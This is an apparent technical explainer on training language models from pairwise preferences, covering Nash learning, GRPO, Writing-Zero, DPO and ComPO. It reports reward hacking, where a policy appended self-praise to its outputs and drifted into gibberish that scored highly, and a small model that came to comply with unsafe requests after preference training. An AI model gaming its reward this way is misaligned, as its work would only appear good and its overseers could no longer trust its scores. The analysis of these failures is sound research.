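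Their alternative, the sign estimator, trains the reward model to agree with the majority on each pair, regardless of the majority's size. This recovers the correct order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that those who like an answer unusually much balance those who like it unusually little. In a test on simulated people modelled on real users, it cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. The population with 70% mild supporters and 30% strong opponents isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator would also choose the harmful option there.

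### How much average benefit pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage from pooling with a quantity called distortion. They assume each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the gap in utility multiplied by a constant $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means users make fewer mistakes. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means training could produce a policy with half the best achievable average utility.

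If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If users would pick the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

The proof uses an example in which a minority's strong preference offsets a majority's weak one. With $\beta = 4.6$, suppose about 19% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against each other. A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but no method can pick out A from these comparisons because every pair is tied.

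The bound approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0 and grows without limit as users become more accurate. This agrees with the example of the two judges, in which the mistakes carried the information about strength of preference.

Gölz and colleagues compare standard preference training, which fits a reward model and then maximises it, with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats. They also consider the common practice of keeping the policy close to the starting model, meaning the model as it was before this training. For large $\beta$, the guarantees are:

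| | Standard preference training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy allowed | between about $\beta$ and the order of $\beta^2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Policy must stay near the starting model | at least exponential in $\beta$ | about $\beta/2$ |

The guarantee for Nash learning has a short proof. Write $U(x)$ for the average utility of $x$. Two straight lines enclose the S-shaped curve of win rates, which gives

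$$P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\big)$$

where $L = 1/4$ is the slope of the curve at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope between a gap of 0 and the largest possible gap. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when $x$ is the Nash policy and $y$ is that best policy. It follows that the best policy's average utility is at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and $L/\ell$ is exactly the lower bound above.

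Standard training can do much worse because a reward model ranks answers by how often they win against the other answers in the data. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer, C. 96.5% of users give C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.22 and B a utility of 0. The remaining 3.5% give B a utility of 1 and the other two 0. B wins 4.4% of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.3%, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C, a policy that has to stay close to it can only choose between A and B, and it chooses B. But A has six times the average utility of B, and users prefer A 71% of the time in direct comparisons. At $\beta = 10$, a version of this example makes the chosen answer more than 600 times worse than the alternative.

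In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. In the example, C dominates the comparisons but rarely appears in the model's output. When the comparisons come from the starting model's own distribution, standard training with a limit on extreme rewards achieves a distortion proportional to $\beta$, the best possible up to a constant factor. So the exponential result is mainly a reason to collect comparisons on the kind of answers the model writes.

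### Cycles and the minimax winner

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A third of people prefer answer A to B, another third prefer B to C, and the rest prefer C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and tosses a coin. A therefore beats B with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23$, and by the same sum B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time. People with complete and consistent rankings produce the same result if a third rank the answers in the order ABC, a third BCA, and a third CAB.

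Giving each answer a single score can't represent this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. We can instead treat the choice as a game in which two players each pick an answer and the evaluators decide who wins. If a player always picks the same answer, the opponent can pick one that beats it two thirds of the time. A player can do better by picking among the answers at random.

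Suppose a player picks A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. The player's win rate, minus one half, is:

- $(c-b)/6$ against an opponent who always picks A;
- $(a-c)/6$ against an opponent who always picks B;
- $(b-a)/6$ against an opponent who always picks C.

The three expressions add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is negative and the opponent can exploit it. They are all zero only if $a = b = c = \tfrac13$. The equal mixture therefore has the best worst case, winning half the time against every opponent. A mixture with the best worst case is a minimax winner, also called a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the idea back to work on voting in the 1960s. When one answer beats each of the others more than half the time, the minimax winner is that answer.

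Christiano argued that the methods he proposed for training on comparisons would reach this solution if they converged. He thought it was the only solution to cyclic preferences that could be sensible, though he noted that this alone didn't make it sensible. He accepted it mainly because no answer in the mixture can be reliably improved upon. If $x$ is in the mixture, for any alternative $y$ there is some plausible third answer against which $x$ does better than $y$. This property was roughly enough to make him happy with an AI's behaviour.

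Standard training handles cycles less well. Suppose the group that prefers A to B shrinks to 30% of the population and the other two grow to 35% each. Munos and colleagues show that a reward model then rates B slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximises reward always answers B, even though A beats B 65% of the time. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the policy would switch entirely to A. The minimax winner changes much less, to 35% A, 35% B and 30% C.

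### How often judges go in circles

Model judges sometimes produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports three-way cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with a much smaller Llama model. When the judges reasoned step by step before comparing, they were more accurate but produced cycles more often.

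These rates don't show that the judges' underlying preferences are cyclic, because random errors create cycles too. Suppose three answers have Bradley–Terry qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge compares each pair once. The verdicts form a cycle 13% of the time, even though the judge's underlying ranking is consistent. To find a real cycle, researchers have to repeat each comparison and check that all three win rates in the cycle stay above one half.

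A real cycle can also come from one model that switches between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) separates a model's pooled verdicts into such rankings. If a model sometimes ranks summaries by accuracy and sometimes by style, its average verdicts can look incoherent even though each ranking makes sense. A developer would then do better to choose which ranking to use for training than to compromise between them.

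### Training against an opponent

Nash learning from human feedback aims to find the minimax winner among policies. Munos and colleagues first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a person would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle, and with enough data its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other answers were in the training set. They then train the policy against an opponent. Both answer each prompt, and the policy's reward is its predicted chance of winning minus one half. Training also penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model.

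Some models can also represent a cycle with less computation than a model that has to read every pair of answers together. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that converts each answer into points on several circles. On one circle, the score of one answer against another is the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then beat each other in a cycle, and multiplying the scores by a suitable constant makes each win rate exactly two thirds.

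In their experiments, being able to represent cycles didn't improve the results by itself. After correcting for answer length, two existing training methods had slightly lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot test, with this model than with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Their own method, which keeps the cycles separate during training and adds a controller against drift, did much better.

The simplest opponent is the policy itself, which is called self-play. In the three-answer cycle, suppose the policy starts with 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. In each round, it multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{6w}$, where $w$ is that answer's win rate against the current policy, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The left half of this table shows what happens, in percentages of A, B and C:

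| Round | Plain self-play | With a pull toward a fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 5 | 9, 17, 74 | 24, 32, 44 |
| 10 | 9, 86, 5 | 36, 36, 28 |
| 15 | 90, 8, 2 | 33, 31, 36 |

Because the policy produces so much A, it learns to produce C, the best reply to A. Then B becomes the best reply to C, and A the best reply to B. After 15 rounds the policy has gone through the whole cycle and is further from the equal mixture than when it started. Its strongest opponent now beats it 64% of the time, up from 57% at the start. Yet each new version won between 51% and 54% of comparisons with the version before it, so a developer who made only those comparisons would have seen an apparent improvement in every round.

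With small enough steps, the average of all the versions does approach the minimax winner. *Direct Nash Optimization* credits this guarantee to the self-play method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). But using the average means storing every past version and choosing one at random for each answer, which takes a lot of memory when each version is a large language model. Developers would prefer a method whose latest version converges.

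Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, achieves this by changing the opponent. The policy plays against a blend of itself and a fixed model, usually the starting model, and each update begins from that blend. The right half of the table uses the same step size, with a weight of one quarter on a fixed model that gives each answer a third. The policy still circles, but it spirals inward. With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the distance from the solution after $T$ rounds is at most

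$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the pull toward the fixed model, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The pull toward the fixed model also changes the solution. If the fixed model had produced 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, a pull of the same strength would have given about 37% A, 24% B and 39% C instead of equal shares. A weaker pull reduces this bias but slows convergence, since halving $\tau$ quadruples the bound. Some bias toward the starting model may be useful, because the preference model is usually most accurate on answers like those the starting model writes.

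Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that another method can reach the original minimax winner without a pull. Each round, the policy makes a provisional update from the previous round's results, then makes its real update based on how answers perform against that provisional policy. This damps the oscillation because the policy reacts to where it is heading. On a three-way cycle, the method circles at first and then converges exponentially fast.

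The proof assumes that some minimax winner gives every possible answer a positive probability. That holds for the cycle of A, B and C, but not for all the text a language model could write, because no minimax winner would give any probability to gibberish that loses to every sensible answer.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that one setting in the practical version of Nash-MD moves the opponent gradually from the current policy to the starting model. Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on a summarisation task, using a large language model to compare the results. Training against the current policy (self-play), the starting model, or a blend of the two produced policies that all beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. The policy trained with a weight of one eighth on the starting model beat the self-play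 policy 59% of the time and the policy trained only against the starting model 84% of the time. It also beat a standard reward-trained policy 60% of the time, though Munos and colleagues caution that the different kinds of learned model make that comparison hard to interpret.

### Whether an unbeaten answer is good enough

Winning at least half the time against every alternative is a demanding test for a policy. If a policy passes, there is no answer that most people would clearly prefer to its own, and this is true even when no consistent ranking exists. But the test leaves several gaps as a standard for good behaviour.

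The minimax winner depends largely on how many people prefer an answer, not on how much they stand to lose. In an example where 70% of people mildly support a harmful option and 30% strongly oppose it, that option wins 51% of comparisons against the only alternative, so the minimax winner always selects it.

It also applies only to the population as a whole. Even if no alternative beats the policy overall, one group of users might strongly prefer something else. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this by letting the policy respond differently to different groups, which may overlap. They require that, within every group, no fixed mixture of answers beats the policy by more than a small margin. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion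 in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Developers need to know in advance which groups matter and who belongs to them.

Cycles expose a weakness in Christiano's reason for accepting the minimax winner. Suppose an evaluator compares three answers to the patient who asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Answer A is clear but doesn't mention bleeding. Answer B buries the warning in a long, detailed explanation. Answer C is short and opens with the warning. The evaluator usually prefers A to B because A is clearer, B to C because B is more detailed, and C to A because the missing warning is obvious when the two are side by side.

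If each of these preferences holds two thirds of the time, the minimax winner gives the patient answer A a third of the time. A passes Christiano's test even against C, because A beats B and C doesn't beat B. But A leaves out the warning, and being clearer than B doesn't make up for that. A pharmacist who considered all three answers together would never show A to a patient, and the evaluator has already noticed the missing warning in one of the comparisons.

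## How comparisons are used to train language models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a reward model, then used the reward model's scores to train the policy. Many developers now convert those scores back into relative judgements before the policy learns from them. Others skip the scores and reward the policy for winning comparisons.

### Turning scores back into comparisons

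The usual tool is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen. A reward model, a judge or an automatic test gives each answer $i$ a score $R_i$, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

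Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how much each update can change the model. PPO, an older method, uses a second network to predict the reward, then compares an answer's actual reward with that prediction to calculate its advantage. GRPO uses the average reward of the group of answers instead of a prediction, so it doesn't need the second network.

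Suppose three answers score 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting the mean, 4, from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.63, gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three answers that score 92, 94 and 96 have the same advantages. The policy therefore learns to write more like the answer that scored 6 and less like the one that scored 92, because each advantage depends only on how a score compares with the others in its group.

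This does little harm, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Dividing by the standard deviation has more effect. Scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a prompt whose answers hardly differ in score affects the policy as much as one whose answers differ twenty times as much. A leave-one-out version of the method avoids this by not dividing. It subtracts the average score of the other answers from each score, which gives −3, 0 and 3 for the first two groups and −0.15, 0 and 0.15 for the third.

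With a pass-or-fail test, an answer's advantage depends on how the rest of the group did. In a group of eight, a passing answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one to pass, but only 0.38 if seven pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

When the scores differ, some answer always beats the average, even if the whole group is bad. Among the four drafts that told a warfarin patient ibuprofen was safe or probably safe, the most cautious would get a positive advantage. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, discuss this problem in training a model to edit an AI judge's written guidelines. Many edits made the judge less accurate, and standard GRPO could reward the least damaging ones. They instead trained the model on only the best four of every 32 edits, and progress became steadier.

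### Winning as the reward

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team at Alibaba, removes the scores from the policy's reward. The team wanted to train a model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, where no test can check an answer.

The first step was to train a judge model. Given a request and two pieces of writing, the judge writes criteria for that request, criticises both pieces, and gives each a mark from 0 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet provided the examples of good judging. It judged 1,000 pairs in both orders, and the 500 where it agreed with the known preference both times were kept. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for giving the preferred piece the higher mark.

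The policy's training goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a request.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares every answer with the reference. An answer gets +1 if its mark is higher and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a loss.
4. If 13 or more of the 16 results are the same, the algorithm skips the request. The reference was probably unusually good or bad, or had some superficial feature that swayed the judge.
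5. The +1 or −1 serves directly as the advantage, with no further normalisation.

Leaving step 4 aside, suppose the judge ranks the 16 answers consistently. An answer with $w$ worse answers and $b$ better ones beats $w$ of the 15 possible references, so its average reward over all draws is $(w-b)/15$. That is 1 for the best answer, about 0.07 for the eighth best, and −1 for the worst. Because the reward depends only on the ranking, a brilliant answer among fifteen mediocre ones gets the same reward as an answer that is barely the best.

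Jia and colleagues compared this with GRPO using an ordinary reward model's scores, starting from both a base model and a model they had already fine-tuned. They tested on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 requests of their own, with a separate reward model scoring the answers.

| Training | WritingBench | Own requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, then scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
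| Base model, then comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, then scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, then comparisons | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The highest WritingBench score is spurious because it went to a model that had begun to produce largely unreadable gibberish.

People also compared the fine-tuned versions on 166 requests. They preferred the version trained on comparisons to its starting point 47 times and preferred the starting point 13 times, a clear improvement. Against the version trained on scores, the comparison-trained version won 28 times, lost 18 and drew 120, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

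The clearest difference was in reward hacking, where a policy exploits weaknesses in the reward instead of doing the task better. A common form in creative writing is to append a passage explaining how well the text meets the request. When training started from the base model, the policy trained on scores wrote answers 45% longer than Writing-Zero's, and such explanations made up 22% of their length, compared with about 4% for Writing-Zero.

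Not all of this can be credited to comparison, because the setups differed in other ways. The comparing judge reasoned in words before its verdict, while the reward model produced only a number, and the training algorithm also changed. The reward model that led to gibberish was actually the more accurate judge on existing pairs of texts. It picked the preferred text 65% and 63% of the time on two in-house tests, compared with 58% and 55% for the comparing judge. Accuracy on existing answers seems to be a poor guide to how well a judge holds up once training pushes a policy to exploit its weaknesses.

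### One answer, two answers or a list

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe three ways to use a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. It can score each answer alone, score two side by side, or score a longer list together. With eight answers to a prompt, scoring each alone takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. In the pairwise case, an answer's reward is its average score over the 14 judgements that include it. Comparing the other seven with one randomly chosen answer, again in both orders, takes 14 judgements in total.

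Scoring answers one at a time can work well where an answer is simply right or wrong. For mathematics, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to mark single answers, then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. This policy did better than policies trained with ordinary reward models or rule-based checkers. The researchers found that the judge had to be much stronger than the policy and that it worked best when it had been trained on that policy's answers.

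For open-ended tasks, *Open Rubric System* has a cleaner test of the format than *Writing-Zero* does. Its judge lists the differences between two answers, writes weighted criteria to suit them, and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion. A program outside the judge takes the weighted average. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and a verdict of 1, and clarity has a weight of 1 and a verdict of −2, the result is $(3-2)/4 = 0.25$. Jia and colleagues also made a version that scores one answer at a time under the same general guidelines. They trained the same policy on the same data with each kind of reward:

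| Benchmark | Reward model | Judge scores one answer | Judge compares two |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Judgemark v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

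Comparing outputs beat scoring them by 1.9 points on average, with more than half of that gain coming from Judgemark. Scoring did slightly better on emotional intelligence. This is decent evidence that comparing helps, though the size of the benefit depends on the task.

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) present weaker evidence in *Elo-Evolve* than their summary suggests. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against the stored answers of three other Qwen models. A judge model compared each new answer with an opponent's answer to the same prompt, and GRPO normalised the wins and losses. Every model had an Elo rating, which is the chess version of a Bradley–Terry quality, and the policy mostly faced opponents with similar ratings.

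Zhao and colleagues report a clear hierarchy, with training on scores at the bottom, a single opponent in the middle and changing opponents at the top. After 500 training steps, win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from a reward model | 49.0% | 37.4% |
| One opponent, Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% |
| One opponent, Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% |
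| One opponent, Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Changing opponents | 51.2% | 38.0% |

Training on single scores produced a higher raw win rate than training against a single opponent for two of the three opponents, and for all three after adjusting for length. The runs also differed in other ways. The scores came from a different model, and in the competitive runs, an answer got no reward if it was more than 300 words longer than its opponent's. That limit can't apply to training on single scores, which has no opponent.

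### Training the judge on pairs and using it on single images

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to improve a judge that scores generated and edited images one at a time. The judge writes a checklist for each case, checks the image against it, and gives a single score. They first trained the judge on about 48,000 annotated examples, then refined it with about 4,000 pairs in which one image was better.

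The first reward tried, based on the Bradley–Terry formula, pushed the judge's scores to extremes. The formula keeps rewarding the judge for widening the gap between the two images' scores, even after it has ranked them correctly. On a scale with a top and a bottom, the judge therefore gives the better image nearly full marks and the other nearly none, so the scores no longer distinguish good images from excellent ones.

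Their replacement has the judge score each image eight times without seeing the other. A score for the better image gets a reward of 1 if it exceeds the worse image's average by a set margin, and 0 if it doesn't. The reverse rule applies to the worse image. For example, if the worse image averages 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, scores of 0.66 and 0.99 for the better image both get a reward of 1. This stage raised the judge's accuracy on one test of edited images from 53.0% to 58.2%.

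Bai and colleagues wanted to keep single scores because they preserve fine distinctions and let the judge assess one image at a time. When they used the judge to train image generators, the results improved on nearly every measure. But their main experiments don't train a generator on direct comparisons, so they don't show which kind of reward is better for training generators.

The generators' training still involved comparing scores, because it used a version of GRPO, which depends on differences between the scores within a group. After 300 steps, the spread of scores within a group had fallen by 15% with this judge and by 51% with a rival judge eight times its size.

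### Comparing two versions of a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on stored pairs of answers without a reward model. Write $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model. Training increases

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

The objective depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the missing constant is a problem here too. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 20%, and training cuts the preferred answer to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, which counts as success under the objective. But the policy gives some other answer 89% of the time, up from 60%, and no evaluator has judged those other answers.

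*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on comparisons can go wrong. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In earlier research, a small Gemma model initially refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency. After DPO on two refusals, with one marked as better, it complied with unsafe requests. The problem is worst when the two answers in a pair are similar.

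ComPO handles such pairs with a comparison oracle that compares two versions of the model. The new version counts as better only if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. A program computes this from the stored pairs, so no evaluator has to answer anything during training. The method then works much like the adjustment of the hearing aid's dials:

1. Make 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, each from the same starting point.
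2. Ask the oracle whether each change is an improvement.
3. Reverse the changes that weren't, add everything up, and discard the small entries. About 1% of the layer's weights remain.
4. Move the weights in that direction, further if more of the changes were improvements. If fewer than a fifth were, don't move at all.

The paper proves a convergence guarantee for a simpler version. If only about $s$ of the $d$ parameters matter at any point, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the slope to $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $s\log(d/s)/\varepsilon^2$, which avoids the usual factor of $d$. But the proof assumes a cost function that is lower for one version than another exactly when the oracle prefers it, and for a flexible model no such function exists. Take three versions that give the preferred and rejected answers these probabilities:

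| Version | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 35% | 20% |

The oracle has no preference between A and B, so their costs must be equal. The same goes for B and C. But it prefers C to A, so C's cost must be lower than A's, which is a contradiction.

The case for ComPO therefore rests on its experiments. The researchers ran DPO on the pairs with clearly different likelihoods, then ComPO on 100 of the pairs with similar likelihoods. With Llama-3-Instruct-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.6% with DPO alone to 35.8% with ComPO added. With Mistral-Instruct-7B, the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, which the researchers attribute to that test favoring long answers. These figures are the best of five runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance. In the trials that the researchers report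 for Llama, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. In one trial, the changes were about 3% and 10% respectively.

### Combining tests with comparisons

An automatic test can supply the absolute judgement that comparisons lack. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, combine tests with comparisons to train agents that fix software bugs. The agent makes eight attempts at each bug, and the project's tests pass or fail each one. When all eight fail, the tests provide no signal, even though one attempt may have found the faulty file while another edited unrelated code.

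Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, has the current policy judge its own attempts:

1. Separate the passes from the failures.
2. Show the policy two failures at a time, in random order, with a known correct fix that it never sees while working on the bug. It picks the attempt that made more progress and says whether its preference is slight, clear or strong.
3. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, giving strong preferences more weight.
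4. Convert the results to a scale from −1 to 1, setting attempts near the middle to zero. Multiply by 0.15 and add this to the test result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A failure can therefore earn at most 0.15, while a pass earns 1. The method can rank passes in the same way. As long as the two multipliers add up to less than 1, the worst pass still earns more than the best failure.

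The cap also depends on the leave-one-out advantages that Wu and colleagues used. Three failures with rewards of 0.15, 0 and −0.15 get advantages of about 0.23, 0 and −0.23, while a single pass grouped with two failures that have zero reward gets 1. GRPO would divide by the standard deviation, so the best of the three failures would count nearly as much as the single pass, with an advantage of 1.22 compared with 1.41.

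On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% after training with the method and 32.1% after training with tests alone. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 34.4% to 35.5%, well within the variation between evaluation runs. In a shorter run of the smaller model, the method reached 33.2%, tests alone 31.0%, and random bonuses of the same size 30.9%, so the gain came from the ranking and not just from variation in the rewards. Ranking the passing attempts as well didn't help.

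The team also tried having the judge score the group of failures together, and having it grade each attempt alone against a list of criteria. Neither method clearly improved on the tests in preliminary experiments, and the team didn't tune either method further. The pairwise method added about 20% to the training time.

*Open Rubric System* adds the two kinds of judgement together. To an answer's result against the reference, it adds a fixed amount for each program-checkable requirement the answer meets, such as a word limit, and subtracts the same amount for each one it breaks. If the training then subtracts the group's average, some of the absolute information is lost. For example, if every answer breaks the word limit, they all lose the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the penalty.

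### Moving and fixed references

The reference that an output is compared with can stay fixed throughout training or change with the policy. Elo-Evolve uses fixed stored answers, although it compares the policy with different ones as the policy improves. Writing-Zero uses a randomly chosen answer written by the current policy, so the reference changes as the policy does. GRPO's group average also changes with the policy.

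A policy's win rate against itself is always 50%, however good the policy is, if ties are split evenly. Both answers come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the better one.

For simplicity, assume that all of a policy's answers to a prompt have the same Bradley–Terry quality and that the fixed reference is an answer from the start of training. The last column shows how often 16 new answers would then all get the same result against that reference.

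| Change in quality since the start | Win rate against itself | Win rate against the fixed reference | All 16 results the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50% | 5% | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | almost never |
| +1 | 50% | 73% | 1% |
| +3 | 50% | 95% | 46% |
| +6 | 50% | 99.8% | 96% |

A fixed reference shows whether the policy has improved, but it becomes useless for training once the policy beats it nearly every time. Jia and colleagues therefore chose a moving reference. They considered using a good answer from an earlier round, but rejected the idea because the policy would soon surpass it. With a moving reference, the rewards couldn't show progress, so they trained a separate reward model to track the policy's improvement. A developer using GRPO on ordinary scores can track progress by plotting the group averages before the algorithm subtracts them.

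Developers can train a model by comparing its outputs with those of its recent versions, and keep some fixed answers aside for measurement. Without those fixed answers, the only record is a series of wins over recent versions, which can hide a gradual decline in quality.

Comparing outputs with a fixed reference still captures only the qualities the judge can detect. In one setting of Elo-Evolve, the policy almost always faced the opponent whose rating was closest to its own. It finished with a higher rating than in the other two settings, but its win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to deterioration in the main opponent, but that opponent's answers were stored before training began and couldn't have changed. More likely, the policy had learned to beat one model's answers, as scored by one judge, in ways that didn't carry over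 to the benchmark.

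## Properties the evaluator cannot see

A policy trained on comparisons improves in the properties its evaluator can detect. The policy's other properties may also change, depending on how they are connected to those.

A simple model gives each output a seen property $u$ and an unseen property $v$. The evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with $u$ as judged quality. True quality depends on both $u$ and $v$, but changing $v$ leaves every win rate the same. For the summary of the battery study, $u$ could be how clearly the summary reads and $v$ how accurately it reports battery life, if the editor hasn't read the study. In the simulated robot tasks of 2017, $v$ was the torque at the joints. (Losses that an evaluator could see, but that are too small to notice in one comparison, are a separate problem.)

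### When the unseen property is unrelated to the seen one

Suppose training makes small random changes, as in the search with the hearing aid's dials. Each change alters $u$ and $v$ by independent, normally distributed amounts with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. An error-free evaluator accepts the change if $u$ rises, and otherwise training undoes it.

Acceptance depends only on $u$, so the accepted changes in $v$ still average zero and still have a standard deviation of $s$. The variances of independent changes add up, so after $n$ accepted changes the total change in $v$ has a variance of $ns^2$ and a standard deviation of

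$$s\sqrt{n}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the spread is 1 after 100 accepted changes and 10 after 10,000. Nothing pushes $v$ in either direction, so if a developer repeated the training many times, $v$ would end up higher in about half the runs and lower in the rest.

Meanwhile, every accepted change raises $u$, by $0.8s$ on average, so $u$ gains about 8 over the first 100 changes. If true quality is $u + v$, a single accepted change has a 25% chance of making the output worse, but after 100 changes the gain of 8 in $u$ is much larger than the spread of 1 in $v$. This kind of drift does little harm while $u$ is still improving quickly.

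Drift in $v$ matters more once $u$ stops improving. A Bradley–Terry evaluator is equally likely to prefer either of two versions with the same $u$, so training keeps accepting changes at random and $v$ keeps drifting. After 10,000 more changes, the spread in $v$ is larger than the total gain in $u$. A developer who compares outputs with a fixed reference is more likely to notice the plateau and stop training.

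Random drift is also more harmful when $v$ starts near its ideal value, because a change in either direction then lowers quality. If true quality is $u - v^2$ and $v$ starts at zero, the average loss after $n$ accepted changes is $ns^2$. With $s = 0.1$, the loss is 1 after 100 changes and 100 after 10,000. A pull toward the starting model limits the drift. If each step also moves $v$ 1% of the way back to its starting value, the spread of $v$ levels off at about 0.7.

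All this assumes that changes in $u$ and $v$ are unrelated. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of −0.1. Each accepted change then lowers $v$ by 0.008 on average. After 100 changes the expected loss is 0.8, which is hard to tell apart from a random spread of 1. After 10,000 changes the expected loss is 80 and the spread is only 10. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the spread grows with its square root, so in a long enough run even a weak correlation between $u$ and $v$ matters more than chance.

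### When the two compete for one budget

A limited budget creates such a link. Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to build a website and spends $u$ of them on its appearance and $v$ on its security, so $u + v = 10$. True quality is $\sqrt{u} + \sqrt{v}$, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The evaluator looks only at the finished pages.

| Hours on appearance | Hours on security | True quality | Win rate against the row above |
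|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 95% |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 95% |
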